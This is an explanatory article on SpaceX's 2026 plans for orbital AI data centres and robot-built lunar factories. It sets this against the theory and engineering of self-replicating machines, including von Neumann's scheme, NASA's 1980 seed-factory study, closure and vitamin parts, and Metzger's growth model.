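# Robots Building Infrastructure in Space: Self-Replication, Human Oversight and an Economy Based on Orbital Computing

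## The plans of 2026 and the background needed to judge them

Robotic space industry means mines, factories and power plants on the Moon or in orbit that machines build and run, with few or no people present. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, and in 1980 a NASA study group sketched a lunar factory that would grow this way. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s to launch lunar material into space along an electromagnetic track. None of these ideas had an obvious customer. In 2026 companies that train and run artificial intelligence became possible customers because they are short of electricity. SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk founded and leads, proposes to run their computers on sunlight in orbit and, later, to have robots on the Moon build the satellites that carry these computers.

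### From Mars to the Moon

As late as May 2025, Musk measured SpaceX's progress by the time left until a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars, and mentioned a lunar base only as a cool thing to do along the way. SpaceX's plans changed within about ten days in early 2026. On 30 January it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to fly up to one million orbital data centres, which are satellites that mainly run computer chips on solar power. On 2 February it took over xAI, Musk's AI company. On 8 February Musk announced on X that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon", which he thought possible in less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars.

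Musk gave speed as his reason for choosing the Moon over Mars. A ship can leave for Mars only every 26 months and takes six months to get there, while one can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* notes that this was equally true when SpaceX preferred Mars, and suggests that the change had a financial cause, since SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted to fund orbital computing. Robert Zubrin, the best-known advocate of Mars settlement, called the new plan a "huge mistake". He argued that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and he doubted that data centres in space could compete with those on the ground.

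### The sequence

SpaceX starts with satellites that it builds in Texas and launches on Starship, its large reusable rocket. *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026) reported that the company has called the constellation Starmind since June 2026. The first model, AI1, has solar panels 70 metres across and supplies its chips with an average of 120 kilowatts, according to SpaceX's *Starmind* page. It sends results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing network of internet satellites, which relays them to the ground. Musk told xAI's staff in February that launches from Earth could add 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing a year, and could eventually reach one terawatt (a thousand gigawatts). To go beyond that, he said, "you have to go to the Moon".

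Musk described the lunar part of the plan most fully on 4 August 2026, in SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. Starships would land "a lot of tonnage" on the Moon, and robots would help to build factories there. The factories would make solar panels and radiators, the surfaces that shed the chips' heat into space. Their raw material would be regolith, the loose rock and dust that covers the Moon, which contains aluminium, titanium and silicon. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, noted from the company's filings that chips and some other parts would still come from Earth. The industry would therefore be "self-growing" only in a loose sense, because it could not copy itself without those supplies. Musk did not say which robots would do the work, but Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, presumed that he meant Optimus, the humanoid robot that his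 car company Tesla is developing.

The plan ends with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that would launch finished satellites from the Moon into deep space without rocket fuel. In his February memo on the xAI merger, Musk put the eventual output at 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year.

Accounts of the August call differ on where the track would come from. In Wall's quotation, robots first scale up manufacturing on the Moon, and this "will enable us to build the mass accelerator". In Gerut's summary, Starships deliver the components from Earth. Robots that assemble delivered components are construction robots, which do not make their own replacements. Making the track on the Moon would first require mines, smelters and workshops there.

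### The dates

Musk has moved some of his target dates earlier, but he has pushed back those for Mars. In 2016 he suggested a landing by 2018, then moved it to 2022, and in 2025 he spoke of five uncrewed Starships leaving in 2026 with Tesla robots aboard, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. He now wants to begin work on a Mars city in five to seven years.

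Musk's predicted dates for orbital computing have moved closer. In November 2025 he expected space to be the cheapest place for AI computing in "not more than five years from now", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis*. By January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had shortened his estimate to two years, "at most three", according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The merger memo of February repeated the shorter estimate, by which space would become the cheapest place between early 2028 and early 2029.

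The launch of the first satellites has also come forward. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before it could sell shares, SpaceX said on 1 June 2026 that it expected to start deployment "as early as 2028". Its Starmind page later offered thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". The most recent first-hand date comes from Musk, who told the investor Ron Baron in early November 2026 that launches would begin in the third quarter of 2027 and that the pace would rise in 2028 and 2029, as reported in VietNamNet's *Elon Musk úp mở một thứ xuất hiện năm 2027*. If both this date and the February estimate held, orbital computing would have between five and nineteen months after the first Starmind satellite to become cheaper than every data centre on Earth. This seems very unlikely, since Musk himself expects the build-up to take most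 of that period, but a first satellite in 2027 is a much smaller and more believable claim.

The lunar plans have hardly any dates to check. In February, Musk gave ten years for a city but no schedule for the factory or the mass driver. One step towards these plans is already late. An internal SpaceX document that Politico saw in 2025 set June 2026 for the first transfer of fuel between two Starships in orbit, but SpaceX had still not demonstrated it by mid-November 2026. Ryan Westerdahl, who spent nearly a decade as an engineer at SpaceX and now heads the company Turion Space, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years".

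### The rivals

Other companies have similar plans. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to the FCC in March 2026 for a constellation of up to 51,600 satellites called Project Sunrise. Cowboy Space wants to launch 20,000. Starcloud, a start-up that relies on Nvidia's chips, has already launched an experimental satellite, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). In May 2025, the Chinese company ADA Space and the Chinese research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing constellation of 2,800.

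Google also has a test satellite in orbit, built with the satellite company Planet. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026), published on Google's site on 1 October 2026, confirmed that it had launched on a shared SpaceX flight. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and has solar panels of about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. Google later reported that one of the chips had produced its first AI response in orbit. Two more satellites should follow in 2027 to test laser links, and the long-term design has 81 satellites flying within a radius of one kilometre. Google calls all this research and avoids the term "data centre", which seems fair because the prototype's panels yield less than a hundredth of the power SpaceX intends for a single AI1.

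### Orbits, distances and units

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the FCC licence for Starmind covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. At 500 kilometres, a satellite moves at about 7.6 kilometres per second and circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half. On most such orbits, it spends up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power.

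A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid this. It runs nearly over the poles, and its plane turns by about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun. The satellite therefore passes over any given place at the same local solar time on every visit. If the orbit follows the line between day and night, the panels stay in sunlight almost all year. SpaceX estimates that solar panels in space yield more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground. However, the number of good paths along that line is limited, which makes them more valuable.

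Launch companies quote prices per kilogram because mass is usually what limits a rocket's cargo. Every kilogram has to reach orbital speed, and the fuel for this makes up most of the rocket's weight at lift-off. In its share filing, SpaceX cited NASA's figures of $18,500 per kilogram as the historical average and about $2,700 for the first version of its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. With Starship, it aims to cut the historical average by at least 99%, to $185 or less. SpaceX also gives its AI1 satellite a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, so each one should weigh about 2,000 kilograms. Launching one would cost over $5 million at the 2010 price and under $400,000 at SpaceX's target price.

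Data centres, on the other hand, go by watts. A watt measures the rate at which a machine uses energy, and electricity is what limits how many chips a site can run. Chip models also change every year or two, while the power supply stays, so watts make a steadier yardstick than a count of chips. Almost all of this power ends up as heat, which the operator has to get rid of. When Musk speaks of gigawatts "per year" he means new capacity added each year, and some comparisons help with his numbers:

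- One AI1 satellite, at 120 kilowatts, would draw about as much as a hundred American homes.
- SpaceX's data centres on the ground had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026).
- AI data centres in the United States used about 4 gigawatts in 2024, by an estimate of the consultancy Deloitte.
- A million AI1 satellites would draw 120 gigawatts.
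- The whole United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. The low end of Musk's figure for the mass driver, 500 terawatts a year, is a thousand times that, added annually.

The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to get there, so an operator on Earth who moves a robot's arm waits at least 2.6 seconds to see the result. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, told Gerut that a text message takes about ten minutes to reach the Moon, which is wrong by a factor of several hundred. A signal takes about that long to reach the near side of the asteroid belt, the ring of rocky bodies between Mars and Jupiter. The belt is never much closer to the Earth than 180 million kilometres, and its far side can be more than 600 million kilometres away, or some 35 minutes by radio. People on Earth can steer a machine on the Moon, though slowly, but they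 can't usefully steer one in the asteroid belt, so it has to handle surprises alone.

### What exists today

Humanity has launched about 28,000 satellites since 1957. Roughly 11,000 working satellites belong to Starlink, the largest constellation, and perhaps 5,000 more belong to other operators, for a total of about 16,000. On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million data center satellites, about 36 times the number ever launched (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026).

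Starship's fifteenth flight, on 13 November 2026, was its second into orbit. The upper stage, called the ship, circled the Earth 14 times and released 26 Starlink satellites. After 22.5 hours, it came down between the mechanical arms of its launch tower in Texas. This was the first time SpaceX had caught a ship returning from space, according to Mediafax's *Imagini incredibile. O navă uriașă a revenit pe Pământ* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster, the first stage that lifts the ship off the ground. The booster's engines shut down early after a low-fuel warning, the guidance system steered it away from the tower, and it blew up over the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights and flown one of them again, but it has never recovered both stages on the same flight or reflown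 a ship.

Sources disagree on whether Starship is in service. SpaceX counted its September flight as a first revenue-generating mission, but KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, published on 20 October, described the rocket as having yet to "enter commercial service". Both orbital flights carried SpaceX's own satellites. Either way, SpaceX is far from the launch capacity it plans. Musk told investors in August that the company's Falcon rockets launch about 2,500 tons a year and that he is working towards a million. SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 tonnes per flight, so launching a million tons a year would take about 10,000 flights, or 27 a day.

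Lunar cargo also depends on refuelling, because Starship reaches low Earth orbit with too little fuel to continue to the Moon. NASA is paying SpaceX for a lunar lander and plans for several tanker flights to fill a depot in orbit, where the lander would refuel. It hopes to land astronauts in 2028, and a White House order of December 2025 calls for work on a permanent outpost to begin by 2030.

The Moon has no factory and no mass driver, and nobody has stood there since 1972. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that a road to the site, a source of energy and lines of communication have to come before any factory, and these do not exist either.

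The plan leaves three questions open. The first is whether robots can build all this, which would require them to mine, refine, manufacture and repair in a place where no workshop has ever operated. The second is who would oversee the robots if there are thousands of them and they keep adding to their own equipment. The third is who would pay for the work and who would own the result. SpaceX's AI income today comes mainly from renting out data centres on Earth, and a lunar factory would need years of spending before it shipped its first panel. Whoever kept funding the work through those years might then hold the machines, the best ground on the Moon and a good share of the sunlit orbits.

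## What makes a machine self-replicating

A self-replicating machine is a machine or set of machines that can make a complete working copy of itself from the materials around it. A car factory doesn't qualify because it makes cars, not car factories. The copy must also be able to make further copies, so a fair trial has to run for at least two generations. The hardest part of the definition to apply is "from the materials around it", because a machine has little left to do if its surroundings already contain a nearly finished copy.

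*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published results of NASA's 1980 study, describes an extreme case. A row of robots is complete except that only the first has its fuse. That robot takes another fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. There are now two working robots, but whoever built the row did almost all the work. A virus is similar, since it brings instructions into a bacterium and uses the bacterium's machinery to carry them out.

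Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty of self-replication by the length of the shortest program that can do it. They give about a million bits for an abstract machine that von Neumann designed, and up to a trillion for a lunar factory that starts from raw soil. On this measure, replication is a matter of degree, and a claim that a robot replicates means little unless we know what it started with.

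Three other processes are easy to confuse with replication:

- **Self-assembly** happens when parts join up without a builder, as molecules do in a growing crystal. Nothing reads a plan, and the crystal can't make anything except more crystal.
- **Repair** keeps existing machines running. If a thousand robots repair each other perfectly, there are still a thousand robots.
- **Growth** adds to the mass of equipment. A lunar industry could grow for decades without being able to copy itself, provided that someone kept sending the parts it couldn't make.

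### Von Neumann's scheme

People often argued that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Another argument was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars, which are simpler than the line.

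In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann described a self-replicating machine with four parts. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies, as long as the right kinds of components are available. A copier duplicates a description without acting on it. A controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. The fourth part is the description, a tape that specifies the other three parts but not itself.

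The machine then works as follows:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape symbol by symbol.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and switches it on.

Let A be the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and φ(X) the description of any machine X. Given φ(X), A builds X and B copies φ(X). So if the machine A+B+C carries the tape φ(A+B+C), it first builds another A+B+C and then copies the tape, reproducing both the machine and its description.

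The tape doesn't have to describe itself, so the infinite regress never begins. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in a language nobody nearby reads. Living cells also use their description twice, reading DNA to make proteins and copying it before they divide. Von Neumann worked out this division between reading and copying a few years before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA.

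The scheme also removes the supposed limit on complexity. If someone adds a description of another machine, D, to the tape, the offspring will contain D and pass it on. They would also pass on a copying error in that part of the tape, so a line of such machines could in principle evolve.

Von Neumann described a physical version only informally. His machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part specified on the tape and throws it back if not. He then moved to a version he could treat with full mathematical rigour, set on an endless checkerboard where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He died before finishing this work. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation in 1995, using slightly richer rules with 32 states. Their machine occupies 6,329 squares, its tape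 takes up another 145,315, and making one copy takes about 63 billion steps.

Later work showed that a machine does not even need a stored description of itself to replicate. In the 1970s, Richard Laing described how a machine could build a small analyser that crawls over the machine and identifies each part. The machine then uses the results to build a copy.

These models establish the logic of self-replication but don't address the engineering. The machine in the sea finds its parts already made, and nothing on the checkerboard has to be mined, smelted or machined.

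### NASA's lunar factory of 1980

The engineering study ran for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. It brought together 18 educators and 15 NASA engineers, according to *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study* (Freitas, 1981). The idea of self-replicating machines already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters", according to a contemporary quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

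One of the study's teams designed a seed factory, the first set of equipment from which a larger industry would grow. It weighs 100 tonnes and spreads out over its first year into a disc 120 metres across. Robots melt the ground into basalt slabs to make a floor. Other robots dig regolith from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and extracts metals with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section casts parts in plaster moulds and trims them with lasers. Assembly robots then fit the parts together and install new machines at the rim, so the disc widens. The team estimated these masses:

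| Subsystem | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Electronics plant (listed in brackets) | 3.0 |
| Assembly, storage and repair robots | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 |
| Total as published | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The team assumed the two headline figures rather than deriving them from these estimates. It chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly because it roughly matched the cargo of four Apollo missions and partly because it lay between earlier proposals. It also assumed that the seed would take one year to make its own mass in new equipment. The team then sized the subsystems to fit, found that the estimated total ranged from below 100 tonnes to above it, and took this as tentative proof of feasibility. This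 is a weak test, since a range that wide would also have fitted a seed of 70 or 140 tonnes. The low total also leaves out the 3 tonnes for electronics. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the numbers are "only crude estimates".

The year is also a working year, equal to two calendar years in the study's table of growth rates, presumably because a solar-powered factory sits idle during the two-week lunar night.

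*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, shows how much the team had to assume about the parts. At 100 grams per part, the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand different kinds. One casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds, all year. Proving that the factory could make each of its own parts would require a full list of them, which the team didn't have because compiling it would have taken tens of thousands of hours. The team argued instead that the factory could make the common types, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes.

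The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a smaller scheme from another workshop of the time, in which a 37-tonne lunar installation would build a second mass driver, chemical plant and machine shop in 90 days. In that time, its chemical plant would produce 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon, along with oxygen. That isn't enough solid material to make another 37 tonnes of equipment, so the plan was to copy only some of the machines.

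The NASA team recommended that work begin immediately on the ground. In the first phase, a robot would assemble a second robot from supplied parts. The second would then have to assemble a third, which the team called the "Fertility Test". In the next phase, the robots would also make useful products. After that they would be supplied with only metal bars and sheets, and in the last phase with only ore and soil. The team estimated that the first demonstration would take five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. It wanted a lunar factory operating early in the twenty-first century, and it asked NASA to study the social, political and military consequences. The first phase is similar to the example of the robot with the fuse, so success in it would have been little evidence that the last phase was possible.

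### Closure, and why the end is the hard part

Closure is the proportion of the things a robotic industry needs to reproduce itself that it can make on site. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three kinds. Matter closure means the system can obtain all its materials and turn them into all its parts. Energy closure means it can produce enough power, in the right form. Information closure means it can direct the whole process. A lunar factory that makes all its parts but is directed by operators on Earth has matter closure without information closure.

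A system with full closure still takes in sunlight and regolith, because nothing can replicate without energy and raw material. Full closure only requires the system to collect and manage these inputs by itself.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that systems making particular products could reach 90 to 96% closure, though none of those systems had to copy itself. Engineers call the missing parts "vitamin parts" because the system needs them in small amounts but can't make them. Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

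A simple calculation shows why the remainder is so hard to eliminate. To get enough of a given chemical element, the factory has to process R = O / (E × I) kilograms of regolith per kilogram of machine, where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the regolith and E is the fraction that the chemical plant extracts. If the plant can extract all the elements from the same batch, the element with the largest R determines how much regolith the factory needs.

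A hypothetical machine might be 30% aluminium and 1% copper, with the rest made of common elements such as iron and silicon. The study gives the regolith of the Moon's dark plains as 6.8% aluminium and 14.4 parts per million copper, and assumes that the plant extracts 93% of each. Each kilogram of machine would then require just under 5 kilograms of regolith for its aluminium and about 750 kilograms for its copper. The factory could therefore reach 99% closure by digging about 5 kilograms of regolith per kilogram of machine, but would have to dig about 150 times as much to make the last 1%.

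The study found the same pattern for real mixtures. All its examples passed 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of regolith. But full closure took 45 kilograms for the lunar factory, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mixture of 84 elements based on what American industry consumed. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

If a self-replicating factory can't make one of its parts, the designers add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own, and some of these may need further machines. The process ends only if each added part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that it must end, since the world's industry makes all its own machines out of a finite number of parts, but they admit that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines can be.

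Chips are the hardest parts for a self-replicating factory to make. A chip plant needs extremely pure materials and very precise tools, many of which contain chips themselves. The study lists the mass of the electronics plant as 3 tonnes in one passage and 7 in another. Either figure looks far too low for modern processors, because just one of the newest machines for printing circuit patterns weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed. Simpler chips need simpler tools, but even those would be a large industry for a 100-tonne factory to include. Chips are also so light that shipping them from Earth costs little, so a lunar company would have hardly any reason to make its own.

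### Ellery's shorter list of parts

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, starts with the materials available on the Moon and asks which machines one could build from them. Ellery's *My Dastardly Plan to Colonise the Universe*, an undated set of slides, proposes ten basic materials that would supply every subsystem of a generic robotic spacecraft. Aluminium replaces copper in the wiring, which in the invented example above cuts the amount of material to be dug up from about 750 kilograms to 5. The steel contains no chromium because it won't rust in a vacuum. Table salt comes from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, but the chemical plant recycles it, so imports need not rise with output.

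Motors and electronics matter most in this scheme because most factory machines are sets of motors under some kind of control. Ellery would make motor cores from iron with up to 3% silicon. At 3%, the silicon quadruples the iron's electrical resistance, which reduces the energy lost as heat. Glass fibre or ceramic would insulate the wires. For electronics he proposes vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. Making them requires nickel, tungsten, silica glass and kovar (an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt), but not a chip plant. Instead of solar cells, he would use lenses to focus sunlight on a device that turns heat directly into electricity, and flywheels to store the energy.

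Ellery's plan has two serious difficulties. First, the nickel, cobalt and tungsten needed for its electronics would have to come from the remains of metallic asteroids buried in lunar craters, and Ellery notes that the size and distribution of such deposits are unknown. Second, vacuum tubes provide far less computing power than modern chips. ENIAC, an American computer from 1945, filled a large room with about 18,000 tubes, while a current AI chip has tens of billions of transistors or more. Tubes might control a smelter or a digger that follows a fixed routine, but they could not run the kind of AI that would let a robot deal with surprises. Ellery's approach therefore improves matter closure but somewhat reduces information closure, unless the factory's computers still come from Earth.

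The mining and ore-preparation hardware that Ellery describes exists but is modest. His group built Kapvik, a 32-kilogram rover with a scoop and an arm. Fitted with a magnetic sensor, it found a storm sewer and a geological fault under the university campus. Ellery would use the same method to look for buried metal. The group also ground artificial regolith in a ball mill for four hours, enough to free single grains of anorthite, the main aluminium mineral of the lunar highlands, and used magnets to extract an iron-bearing fraction. The group tested nickel-titanium alloy wires as artificial muscles too. They pulled well but could move only about once a second and shortened by only 5%.

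Each of these tests covers one step and uses equipment made on Earth. Ellery also proposed a 100-kilogram payload called Hephaestus that would have linked several steps on the Moon, from raw mineral to printed aluminium. He says the Canadian Space Agency was not interested.

### Four test cases

A 3D printer that prints most of its own parts makes parts for a copy, but it doesn't replicate itself. RepRap, a family of printers with freely available designs, comes close to printing most of its parts. The printer makes its own plastic brackets and fittings, while its owner buys the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and plastic, and then assembles the machine. The share of parts it prints overstates how close it is to self-replication, because the parts it can't print are the difficult ones. It also lacks energy closure, meaning it can't supply its own energy, and it depends on a person for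 information at every step of assembly.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on water, sugar and a few salts, and under good conditions it doubles in as little as 20 minutes. It counts as self-replicating because it makes all its own working parts, including the machinery that reads its DNA. Its genome holds about 9 million bits, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the program that the NASA team allowed for the lunar factory. The bacterium needs so little information partly because it takes in identical molecules that are ready to use, while the factory has to start with crushed rock.

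Freitas and Gilbreath treat Earth's industrial economy as the one proven case of machines that can make all machines. This is true only if the people who run it count as part of the system. It isn't true of a single country, at least for chips, because the United States depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced ones. An economy also normally grows rather than producing a second, separate economy, so "growing industry" describes it better than "replicator".

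Suppose a lunar base makes all its own equipment except the chips, which account for 1% of the equipment's mass. The base is 99% closed by mass, but it isn't self-replicating under the strict definition because it can't complete a working robot without a delivery. In practice it would come close, since a 100-tonne base would need only one tonne of imports to double. Whoever ships that tonne could also halt the growth by withholding it, which gives people on Earth a means of control they wouldn't have over a full replicator.

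SpaceX wants its lunar factories to produce satellites full of chips. Chips that go into the satellites are part of the product, so only those in the factory's own robots and controllers count against closure. A company could therefore import thousands of tonnes of AI chips every year and still run a factory that can almost reproduce itself.

Philip Metzger, a planetary scientist who modelled the growth of a lunar industry while he worked at NASA, refuses to call such an industry a self-replicator because the word suggests one machine that makes copies of itself. He envisions many specialised machines that supply each other over a network, as they do on Earth, with none able to reproduce alone. Avoiding the term also suits an industry that begins with heavy imports and replaces them one by one. Its progress would be measured by the kilograms it must import from Earth for each tonne of new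 equipment, a number that could fall for decades without reaching zero.

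## How fast a robotic industry could grow

How fast a lunar industry grows depends on how long its equipment takes to make its own mass in new equipment. An industry that starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year passes 100 million tonnes after 20 years. If it doubles every five years, it reaches 1,600 tonnes in the same time. An industry that doubles slowly could take a century to become useful, even if it needs fewer imports every year.

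### From the mass of a factory to its doubling time

Equipment that weighs M kilograms and makes r kilograms of parts an hour needs M / r hours of work to make its own mass. On the Moon this needs two corrections. Solar-powered machines stop in the dark, so they work only a fraction d of the time. The first metals refined from regolith will also be weak, so designers have to use more of them, which multiplies the mass of the next set by a "crudeness factor" c. A year has 8,766 hours, so the reproduction time in years is:

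T = c × M / (r × d × 8,766)

If a set of machines takes T years to make one complete copy of itself, and both sets then keep working, the industry doubles every T years. If every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds continuously and a doubling takes 0.69 × T years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The copy need not be exact. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines doubling as twice the mass, energy production and output of machines.

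If a fraction b of the equipment breaks down each year, the growth rate drops from 1/T to 1/T − b. An industry whose machines last no longer than T on average therefore never grows, because all its output goes into replacements.

### Metzger's model

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues used a spreadsheet to model a lunar industry through six generations of equipment. The first generation weighs about 7.7 tonnes and consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three robots for assembly and repair. Each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, so all eight make 4 kilograms. On high ground near the poles, where the Sun rarely sets, the machines could run 70% of the time.

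The first set would then make 4 × 0.7 × 8,766 kilograms of parts a year, or about 24.5 tonnes. With a crudeness factor of 2.5, the next set weighs about 19 tonnes, so T is just over nine months. This simplified estimate counts the robots and electronics that come from Earth as if the printers made them, and assumes that assembly keeps up with printing.

In the model, most of a generation's machines are normally retired after two years. By the simple arithmetic, the first set would build about two and a half successor sets in that time. As the alloys improve, the crudeness factor falls to 1.5 and then to 1, when a set could build more than six. But some of that output has to be other equipment. The third generation, for example, must build 80 tonnes of construction equipment so that the fourth can have dust-free laboratories for making electronics.

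Metzger and colleagues report two main outcomes:

| | Half speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Landed from Earth | 12 tonnes | 41 tonnes |
| Equipment at the end | 156 tonnes | up to 40,000 tonnes |
| Robots at the end | 60 | up to 100,000 |

Halving the speed shrinks the final industry by a factor of about 250. Compounding over six generations accounts for a factor of 64, and fixed requirements such as the laboratories presumably account for much of the rest, since they are a larger burden on a small industry. The slow version is designed to hold the industry near 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics, which keeps imports low but delays the benefits by about eight years. The 12 tonnes and the 100,000 robots therefore belong to different scenarios.

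The results are almost as sensitive to sunlight. Away from the poles the machines could run only 40% of the time instead of 70%, and Metzger and colleagues find that this cuts net growth by more than a factor of ten. A reduction of about that size is expected, because (40/70)⁶ is roughly 1/29.

Printer speed is the weakest assumption. Commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and the team calls half a kilogram "a high estimate". At 0.1 kilograms an hour, the formula gives almost four years for a single successor, and the team expects a generation to last up to ten years. Extra printers help only up to a point because the industry has to copy them too. Even if printers were the only equipment that mattered, at that speed a 300-kilogram printer would need just under six months to print its own mass. The paper gives about three months, which seems to be an error.

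The team proposes to solve this by printing moulds instead of parts, casting the parts in aluminium or iron and having robots finish them. It expects this method to reach 1 kilogram an hour. But the metal refinery and the plastics plant together produce only 4.15 kilograms an hour, barely more than the printers already use. Faster manufacturing would therefore require more refining equipment, which would add to the mass that has to be copied.

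### What happens to the last 1%

Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5% of its mass. Metzger and colleagues want the last four generations to make 90, 95, 99 and finally 100% of their electronics on the Moon. An example shows why they don't stop at 99%. Suppose an industry of 100 tonnes doubles every year and imports 1% of the mass of its new equipment:

| Year | New equipment in tonnes | Imports in tonnes |
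|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 512 |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 16,384 |
| 20 | 52 million | 524,288 |

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole requires launching about four kilograms into low Earth orbit. At that ratio, delivering the imports for year 10 would require launching about 2,000 tonnes, slightly less than SpaceX's Falcon rockets now lift in a year. The imports for year 20 would require launching 2.1 million tonnes, twice the annual capacity that Musk is aiming for.

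Others have worried less about the last 1%. Freitas and Merkle quote a designer named Pineda, who aimed for a lunar factory that was 99% self-replicating by weight and thought that the rest, such as control electronics and lubricants, "wouldn't be prohibitively expensive to import". He may be right about the cost. At SpaceX's target of $185 per kilogram, launching the imports for one tonne of new equipment into low orbit would cost about $7,400, however large the industry gets. The imports are worth buying if a tonne of lunar machinery earns more than their full cost.

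The industry can't keep growing faster than its supply of imports unless it reduces the imported share. If that share stays fixed and launch capacity grows by 20% a year, the industry will eventually grow by 20% a year too. To double annually from year 10 to year 20 on a constant 512 tonnes of imports, it would have to cut the share from 1% to 0.001%. Shipping chips from Earth therefore makes sense for a small base but rules out decades of yearly doubling.

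### The case for explosive growth

The argument that a lunar industry could outgrow Earth's within decades has five premises:

1. A set of lunar equipment can make more than its own mass in parts within a year or two.
2. The Moon has the elements that the equipment needs.
3. Robots can assemble and repair everything without people on site.
4. Machines last much longer than they take to reproduce.
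5. Land and sunlight don't run out for a long time.

If all five hold and the industry reinvests its output, growth compounds. Metzger and colleagues start from the energy use of their fifth generation, 10¹⁵ joules a year, and triple it annually. That starting figure is equivalent to about 32 megawatts, or the power of some 260 AI1 satellites. At that rate, the industry would pass the energy use of the United States after 11 years and, by their estimate, reach a million times that after 12 more. These later figures are extrapolated from a model that covers only the first six generations.

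Much of the output in the first premise would come from processes nobody has run on the Moon. When Metzger and colleagues wrote their paper, NASA had developed and field-tested only basic methods of extracting oxygen from regolith. They argue that industry on Earth already does the other steps and that adapting them "should not be difficult". This is plausible for any single step, but the steps also have to work together, and a refinery running at a third of its planned rate would limit the printers it supplies to a third of theirs.

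Zubrin pointed out in the 1990s that the Moon is short of hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon. Metzger and colleagues answer that the ice since found near the lunar poles contains all three, and they would use it to make plastics and rubber. But they also call this ice "a limited resource" and want to move the centre of the industry to the asteroids as soon as possible. Their crudeness factor covers parts that still work if they are made heavier, so it doesn't help with parts that need an element the factory can't get.

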